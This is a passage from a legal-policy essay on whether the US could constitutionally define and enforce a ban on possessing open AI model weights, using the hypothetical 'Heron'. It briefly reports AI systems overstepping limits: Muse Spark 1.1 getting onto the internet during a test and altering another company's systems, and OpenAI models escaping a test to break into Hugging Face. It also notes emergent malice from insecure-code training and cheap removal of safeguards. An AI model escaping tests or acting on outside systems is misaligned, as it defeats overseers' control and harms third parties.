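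The developer may also have a right to a hearing. Mark and Scher expect that courts would normally require one before the government withdraws a licence, but would let the government act first in an emergency. They cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food without a prior hearing. The comparison is weaker for weights already online, because a designation would not remove downloaded copies the way the seizure removed the food.

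### Paying for deleted files

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The closest cases on whether it would have to pay the translator for deleting Heron are about gun accessories.

A bump stock uses a rifle's recoil to make the rifle fire rapidly. In 2018 the federal firearms agency decided that bump stocks were machine guns, and it told owners to destroy them or hand them in by March 2019. Some owners sued for compensation and lost. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), a federal appeals court reasoned that Congress had banned new machine guns in 1986 and let the agency interpret that ban, so people who bought bump stocks later had always owned them subject to the risk that the agency would decide they were machine guns. The reasoning became much weaker in 2024, when the Supreme Court held that bump stocks are not machine guns.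 It also wouldn't help a government that banned weights, because owners would have had no warning from an earlier law.

The cases on large magazines are more useful. In 2018 New Jersey reduced the legal limit from fifteen rounds to ten, including for magazines that people already owned. The Third Circuit found no taking, because owners could alter a magazine to hold fewer rounds, transfer it to someone who could lawfully have it, or in some cases register the gun. A trial judge in California thought that owners there would probably win a similar claim, but an eleven-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2021. (The Supreme Court later vacated that decision because of a new ruling on the right to bear arms.)

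These decisions suggest that Congress should offer holders some alternative to deletion, such as transferring the file to a licensed laboratory. Most claims would be small, because compensation is normally market value and Heron was free. But a company that spent $200,000 fine-tuning Heron for its own business would lose something of value, and the developer could claim far more. Mark and Scher don't analyse takings, but they warn that a developer may be entitled to compensation because of the money it has invested in a model. In response, the government could cite an 1887 case in which the Supreme Court let Kansas ban the making of alcohol without paying the brewers.

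### If weights are speech

If the developers win the dispute over whether weights are speech, the level of scrutiny would depend largely on why the Secretary listed Heron. If Heron can break into a hospital's computers by itself, the government can argue that it is restricting what the file does, as in the DeCSS case, and ask for intermediate scrutiny. If Heron is dangerous because it explains in English how to grow a pathogen, the law seems to target information, and strict scrutiny is more likely. Mark and Scher expect licensing rules to raise both issues, since examiners test language models largely by reading what they write.

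Preventing mass murder is plainly a compelling interest. Under strict scrutiny, the government would find it harder to show that no less restrictive law would work. The translator's lawyer could suggest a ban on supplying Heron, or an offence of possessing it with intent to hurt people. The government would have to explain why a serious danger would remain under those laws, and how the copy on her laptop adds to it.

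The best precedent for a ban on possessing weights is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The State Department had designated the party a terrorist organisation, and federal law bans giving such organisations "material support", including training. The Supreme Court accepted that the ban restricted this speech because of its content, but upheld it by six votes to three. It reasoned that even peaceful help could free a group's resources for violence or lend it legitimacy.

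Mark and Scher argue that releasing a dangerous model, like supporting a terrorist group, removes obstacles for people who want to do harm. They also point out that the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* didn't have to prove that either of the groups in the case was about to attack the United States. *Holder* therefore helps justify a ban based on speculative harm, but it helps less with a ban on possession, because someone who only keeps a copy of the weights isn't helping anybody. The Court stressed that the law banned only support given to a foreign terrorist group or coordinated with one, and that Americans could still say what they liked independently.

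Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would rely on *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had made it unlawful for app stores and hosting companies to serve TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the law burdened speech and unanimously upheld it, because the app collected data on 170 million Americans and China could force ByteDance to hand the data over. The Court gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security. A 2008 Arizona case that Mark and Scher cite also favours the government. The judge refused to dismiss charges that an engineer had illegally exported nuclear simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

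But the TikTok law didn't punish anyone for keeping the app on a phone, and its justification wouldn't apply to most open-weight models. A model that runs on the translator's laptop, with no internet connection, can't send her data to Beijing. The government would have to justify a ban by what the model can do, and would need strong evidence about Heron in particular.

The translator could also argue that she has a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, the Supreme Court thought that having to request propaganda, such as an issue of the *Peking Review*, would deter people from receiving it. A law that let her keep Heron only if she registered with the Commerce Department would have a similar defect if, as Barthold argues, *Lamont* also protects access to a model's answers. *Stanley* would strengthen her argument because she runs the model at home, although *Osborne*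 shows that a serious enough harm can outweigh the right recognized in *Stanley*.

Finally, she could challenge the whole statute as overbroad. It has no exceptions, so it covers safety researchers, historians of technology, and people who have removed all of Heron's abilities except translation.

### Safeguards for licensing speech

Designating a model would work like a prior restraint on a developer who hasn't yet released it, even though a possession offence is not itself a prior restraint. Any sensible version of the law would also license laboratories to keep designated models. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out how a government may license speech.

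Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court still overturned his conviction, because a cinema owner whose film the censors rejected had to go to court himself, with no guarantee of a quick decision. It held that a censor must promptly either grant a licence or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Any restraint before that court rules must be brief and only preserve the status quo, and the court must rule quickly.

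Mark and Scher think a licensing law for AI could meet these conditions if it also had clear standards for approval. Courts don't require the full procedure for rules that don't depend on content, such as permit requirements for public parks. Mark and Scher argue that many safety tests should be treated the same way because they check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming, rather than for opinions. They admit that the distinction is blurry because training can have unintended effects. For example, models that researchers trained to write insecure code became malicious in unrelated conversations. A developer could therefore complain that training a model to pass the government's tests also changes what it says about other subjects.

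Vagle proposed in October 2026 that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This seems wise, because if courts later decide that weights are speech, they could strike down a system without those protections, along with every designation made under it. Including the protections unnecessarily would waste some government time and money on hearings. Mark and Scher similarly advise policymakers to assume a high level of protection. The main drawback is delay, because the government would have to gather evidence that can persuade a judge while people keep downloading the model.

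### Foreign models

If Heron came from China, the president might try to block it with sanctions instead of waiting for Congress. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, lets the president restrict dealings with foreign countries in an emergency. But the president cannot use it to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format. The Act's examples include films, photographs, compact discs and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption to block President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because people used the app to share videos and other such material.

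Whether weights qualify for the exemption is unsettled. A file of numbers on a disc looks like the items on the list, but the government could argue that the translator wants a tool, not information. Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran already deny the exemption to exports of software subject to export controls. The exemption limits only what a president can do under the sanctions statute, so Congress could pass a separate ban, as it did with TikTok in 2024.

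Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 29 January 2025, nine days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. The bill would have banned importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. It would also have banned exporting such technology to China and conducting most joint research with Chinese institutions.

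For a willful import, the bill borrowed the criminal penalties of export control law, which are up to twenty years in prison and a $1 million fine. An import that wasn't willful could still bring a civil penalty. The $100 million fine was for companies that broke the bill's separate ban on research. TechInformed (2025) reported that the bill would stop Americans from downloading DeepSeek R1, but wrongly listed the $100 million fine as a penalty for companies that did so.

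The bill did not mention possession, so someone who downloaded R1 before the ban began could have kept it. The bill also did not define "importation", so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered a person in Ohio who downloaded a Chinese model from an American website's server in Virginia.

In other ways the bill was very broad. It covered any technology or intellectual property that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and defined intellectual property to include every copyrighted work. Developers train language models on books and other text, so the bill, read literally, banned importing a Chinese novel or the *Peking Review*. A court would have had to narrow the definition drastically or strike it down. Gupta and Reddie (2025) raised a different objection in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, arguing that the bill would hurt American technical dominance.

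The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. In June 2026 the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2025) still listed that referral as the last action, and the bill will expire with this Congress in January 2027. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Tom's Hardware) describes the administration's own push for a ban that summer, which did not result in one.

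Congress has since turned to narrower measures. On 1 October, two House members introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would stop federal agencies from using or buying Chinese models, or software built on them, with exceptions that include security research. Zhou notes that the bill could affect American companies that sell such software to the government. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that two House committees recommended in November keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Rules on what the government buys are much easier to defend than a ban on private possession, because the government is deciding what it will use itself.

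Two other proposals cover dangerous models from any country. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft from September would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Neither appears to make it a crime for a private person to keep a file.

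### A version that might survive

A careful drafter could rewrite the original sentence like this:

1. The Secretary may list a model only if published tests show that it gives people without specialist training substantial help in causing mass deaths, beyond what they could get from other available sources.
2. The Secretary must ask a federal court to confirm the listing within 14 days, and must prove the case there. The Secretary may forbid further distribution while the court decides, but for no more than 60 days.
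3. Starting 90 days after the court confirms the listing, it is a crime to possess the model's weights, or a modified version that still meets the test in clause 1. The holder must have obtained the file through interstate commerce. The holder must also know that it is the listed model or a version of it, and that the Secretary has listed the model.
4. A holder may delete the file, transfer it to a licensed laboratory or apply for a research licence. An applicant may keep the file until the Secretary decides, which must happen within 30 days. If the Secretary refuses, the government must justify the refusal in court.
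5. The government must compensate holders for documented work on the model that the ban makes worthless.

The knowledge requirement in clause 3 follows the law at issue in *Holder*, which requires a person to know that a group is a designated terrorist organisation or that it engages in terrorism. The temporary ban on distribution in clause 2 is the part most likely to fail. If weights are fully protected speech, a judge might require proof that immediate harm is nearly certain, as Justice Stewart did in the Pentagon Papers case, and tests of a model could hardly show that.

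Under this version, the translator has broken the law only if she has heard about the listing and still keeps Heron after the 90 days. A business that unknowingly buys a product containing Heron is also innocent. Such purchases could be common. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

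The statute would also miss models that become dangerous only after someone modifies them. The committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a capable Chinese model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If the Secretary tests only the released version, a model that refuses to discuss pathogens stays legal until somebody removes the refusals. Testing modified versions as well would catch these models, but the list could then grow to include many models people use for ordinary work, which would make the statute overbroad again.

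Clause 1 leaves out models that are dangerous in other ways, such as those that could help with fraud or ordinary hacking, or evade human control. Congress could add these, but each would need its own evidence. Mark and Scher expect some courts to find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract, while help with biological weapons fits *Holder* better.

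## Could a ban on weights be defined and enforced?

Suppose a court confirms the listing of Heron, the imaginary model in the draft statute, and the police later seize a laptop containing an unlabelled weights file. An examiner would have to work out whether the file is Heron or a version of it. Congress could have the examiner compare the file byte for byte with Heron, trace which models it was derived from, estimate how much computing went into training it, test what it can do, or find out what its maker built it for.

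### Exact copies

The easiest way to detect a banned file is to compare its hash with those of known banned files. Two different files almost never have the same hash, so a match is nearly conclusive, and a website can check every upload automatically. But many different files can hold the same model, so this method can miss copies.

Each layer of a network contains "hidden units", which each calculate one number and pass it on. A tiny network might have one input and two hidden units. Unit A multiplies the input by 2, unit B multiplies it by 3, and the output is 5 times A's result plus 7 times B's. An input of 1 gives 5 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 31, and the file stores the weights as 2, 3, 5, 7. If the file lists unit B first, along with its connections, the weights become 3, 2, 7, 5. The output is then 7 × 3 + 5 × 2, which is still 31.

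Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, show that the same holds for a standard type of layer in large language models. A large model has dozens of these layers, and a layer with *n* units has *n*! possible orderings (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1). That is 3,628,800 orderings for ten units and about 3.6 × 10¹³⁰¹⁹ for 4,096 units. Each ordering makes a file with a different hash, but the model gives the same answers apart from tiny rounding differences.

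Ordinary rounding or fine-tuning of the weights changes the file's hash, so a list of hashes would cover only the developer's original download and altered copies that officials already knew about.

Websites that scan for known abuse images have a similar problem, because people resize and recompress photographs. Microsoft's PhotoDNA deals with it by shrinking a picture, removing the colour and measuring how the brightness changes across a grid. A resized copy gives nearly the same measurements as the original, because edited copies that look alike to a person also have similar patterns of light and dark. Weights have no visual appearance to compare, and reordering them can move every number without changing what the model does. An examiner who doubts a match between two weights files also can't check it by eye, as a moderator can with a PhotoDNA match, and has to rely on more statistics.

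### Ancestry

Those statistics work well for detecting whether two models are related. When someone fine-tunes a model, its hidden units normally stay in the same order, so unit 17 in the new version still resembles unit 17 in the original. If two models started training from different random weights, there is no reason to expect their seventeenth units to be alike. Zhu and colleagues shuffle one model's units many times and compare each shuffled version with the other model. If the real order matches better than all of 999 shuffled ones, the chance of getting that result from unrelated models is 1 in 1,000.

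They applied this kind of test to all 210 pairs among 21 models and correctly identified the 69 related pairs. One of the models had undergone extra training equal to 37.5% of the original model's training. The test fails if the units are reordered after fine-tuning, so the researchers designed another that first matches corresponding units. It identified every related pair they tried, even after they had retrained entire layers from scratch, and it behaved as it should on 141 unrelated pairs.

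Such tests can also take little time and computing power. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and returns a result in about two minutes on a laptop. It found the right parent for all 13 models that had one among the candidates, and made no false match in 107 comparisons with the wrong candidate. Rounding hardly affects the result. On a scale where identical weights score 1, a compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool can also estimate how much of a merged model came from each parent, which would help with a file that is one-tenth Heron. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a similarly perfect separation of fine-tuned, trimmed and rounded descendants from independent models in its benchmarks.

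The tool made no mistakes in 107 comparisons, but a tool that was wrong 2.8% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts about 2.9 million of them, and a tool with that error rate would wrongly flag about 81,000. The true rate is probably far lower, but a test this small can't show it. The original test by Zhu and colleagues is better in this respect because the user chooses the error rate. With a cut-off of one in a billion, a search of 2.9 million unrelated models should produce about 0.003 false matches. That guarantee applies only to models with the same architecture and depends on assumptions about how the developer trained them.

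A model can also be related to Heron without being descended from it. If Heron's developer made it by fine-tuning a lawful model, every harmless model that other people fine-tuned from the same parent is Heron's sibling and could match it. The examiner would have to show that the file is closer to Heron than to their common parent. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when it can't separate two closely related candidates, because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake.

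Ancestry tests also can't detect distillation, because a model trained on Heron's answers inherits none of Heron's weights, even if it can do the same things. Comparing models' outputs might help. *TokenPrint* (2026) describes running models on 250 factual prompts and measuring how far the words they favour overlap. The overlap follows known relationships between models, but it can't reliably prove where a particular model came from.

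The draft statute covers a modified version of Heron only if it can still give the dangerous help, so an examiner would use an ancestry test to pick out suspicious files and then test what they can do. This keeps harmless related models outside the ban, but it does little to protect people who don't know what they have. There could be many such people, since more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent model.

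### Computing, ability and purpose

A threshold based on training computation, like the 10²⁶ operations in the January 2025 export rule, is precise but goes out of date quickly. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, then after three years a developer could match a model that took 10²⁶ operations with one that took a sixteenth as many, and the new model would be legal. Distillation makes the count even less informative. According to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the company distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model, Muse Spark. Counting only the operations that trained Muse Glimmer would leave out the computation used to train Muse Spark.

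Measured ability is closer to what governments worry about, but a fixed threshold would soon cover many models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British finding from March 2026 that no public model could complete a realistic simulated attack on a company from start to finish. Kimi K3, which is free to download, completed one in July. If Parliament had banned models with that ability in March, the ban would have covered Kimi K3 four months later.

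The result also depends on the test. On a different set of 41 hacking tasks, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models averaged about 20. If legislators keep raising the threshold as models improve, a model that is illegal one year can be legal the next without being any less dangerous.

The draft statute has a subtler version of this problem, because whether it bans a model depends on what that model adds to other available sources. Once Heron is widely available online, an equally dangerous model adds nothing and is not banned. Congress could fix this by leaving listed models out of the comparison.

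Britain's purpose test requires no measurement, but it doesn't cover general-purpose models. For those, the most workable definition is probably a public list of named models, which officials would choose by testing. Hashes could be used to screen for listed models automatically, and ancestry tests could be used to find altered copies.

### Where enforcement could reach

A search for banned weights would naturally start with hosting sites. If each of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face took two minutes to scan, a hundred ordinary computers could scan them all in about forty days. The site's records might also show which accounts had downloaded Heron, though not who still had it.

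Large models also need a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 2.8 trillion weights, most of which the company stores in 4 bits, or half a byte, each. At that size, the weights would take up about 1.4 terabytes, though the real download is somewhat bigger because some parts use more than 4 bits. Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Few individuals own that many, so most users would have to rent them from a cloud company, which a government can license, inspect or fine.

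Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, which take up 15 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Verdict reports that Meta tested a 17-gigabyte version on MacBooks, and Meta advertises that the model needs no cloud service or internet connection. A home connection of 100 megabits a second could download the 17-gigabyte version in about 23 minutes and Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes in about 31 hours.

So a hobbyist can possess even Kimi K3, though running it is harder. The model uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, but the selection changes from token to token. A laptop that had to fetch them from a fast drive, at 7 gigabytes a second, would need about seven seconds per token. A 1,000-token answer would take two hours, and a hacking job that needed a million tokens would take almost three months. Hardware therefore limits use of the largest models much more than it limits possession.

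A ban would be hardest to enforce against somebody who runs a small model offline on their own laptop. No host or cloud company would see the model, and the police would usually find the file only if they searched the laptop for another reason.

### The fight over Kimi K3

American officials came close to testing some of this in the summer of 2026. Sharma recounts that Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Between those dates, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale, covert distillation of American models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and raised the possibility of putting Chinese companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports these statements but doubts that distillation explains most of Kimi K3's performance. He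 quotes Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, who also doubted it. Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions of its own.

The industry's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), concedes that after a release, "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse". (Ancestry tests make a modified file easier to trace, but only for someone who already has it.) The letter still opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in open models. Google and OpenAI were not among the first signatories but signed within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), that left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had declined.

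Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". In his statement, which Anthropic published, he argued that banning American businesses from using these models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supported tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access favours defenders. He wrote that in biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

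Critics thought this amounted to a ban. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues in its full headline that the company wants to ban whatever makes open models good. Whether mandatory testing works as a ban depends on what happens to a model that fails, which Amodei's statement doesn't specify. Both sides also had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells the chips that people use to run open ones.

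On 4 August, officials showed AI companies a framework for voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. People familiar with the meeting told reporters that the framework left out open-weight models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials were still considering whether to include them later. No public document confirms the exclusion. Forlini (2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and Tech Brew reported that the White House had not commented on the exclusion. Leaving open-weight models out of voluntary tests doesn't protect them from a future ban.

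A reasonable defence of the exemption is that testing a model's safeguards achieves little if anyone can download the model and remove them. But officials could still learn something useful by testing what the model does without its safeguards. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown, points out in Tech Policy Press that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy saw no sense in testing the closed model but not its open successor.

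### Would a ban work?

MacCarthy makes the best case that a ban could work. He thinks banning all open models would be terrible, but he wants to outlaw any that fail a safety review. People get weights from sites like Hugging Face or run models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these. Determined people would still find copies, as they find illegal guns and abuse images, but ordinary companies would find the model about as unattractive as anything else on the dark web. He accepts that servers and companies abroad are a real gap, and suggests closing it through agreements with China on narrow shared dangers such as biological weapons.

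The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. The reposting of the AACS key supports his view, although a terabyte of weights is much harder to pass around than a 16-byte key. MacCarthy's comparison with guns is weaker than it looks, because smugglers have to bring in every gun separately, while one surviving copy of a model can be duplicated for everybody.

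A ban on weights could also hinder legitimate security work. In July, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test broke into Hugging Face. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards interfered because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. An exemption for security researchers would help in such a case only if the victim already had permission when the attack happened.

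Brookings warns that banning Chinese models would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares such a ban to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars and raise prices. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, would prefer that the United States develop its own safer open models. Safer models might attract ordinary users, but they wouldn't stop people who wanted dangerous models from using them.

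A ban would also deprive other countries of a safeguard. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open weights to smaller states as insurance against losing access to American models, as happened in June. In November, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* how a ban would affect this kind of digital sovereignty and whether anyone could implement one. In December, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, made a similar case for open weights on behalf of activists living under authoritarian governments.

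A ban that some people evade would probably still reduce fraud a lot, but it would offer little protection against a disaster that one person could cause. Suppose each person who wants Heron has an independent 5% chance of getting a copy despite the ban. If 10,000 fraudsters want it, about 500 will get it. If 20 people want it to start a pandemic, the chance that at least one gets it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, compared with certainty if nothing stopped them.

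Congress could achieve most of that 95% with a ban on supply, which would close off hosting sites and cloud services. Making possession a crime as well would give companies a stronger reason to delete their copies and let the police arrest people who have Heron before they use it. But it would also threaten the translator in Denver with prison.
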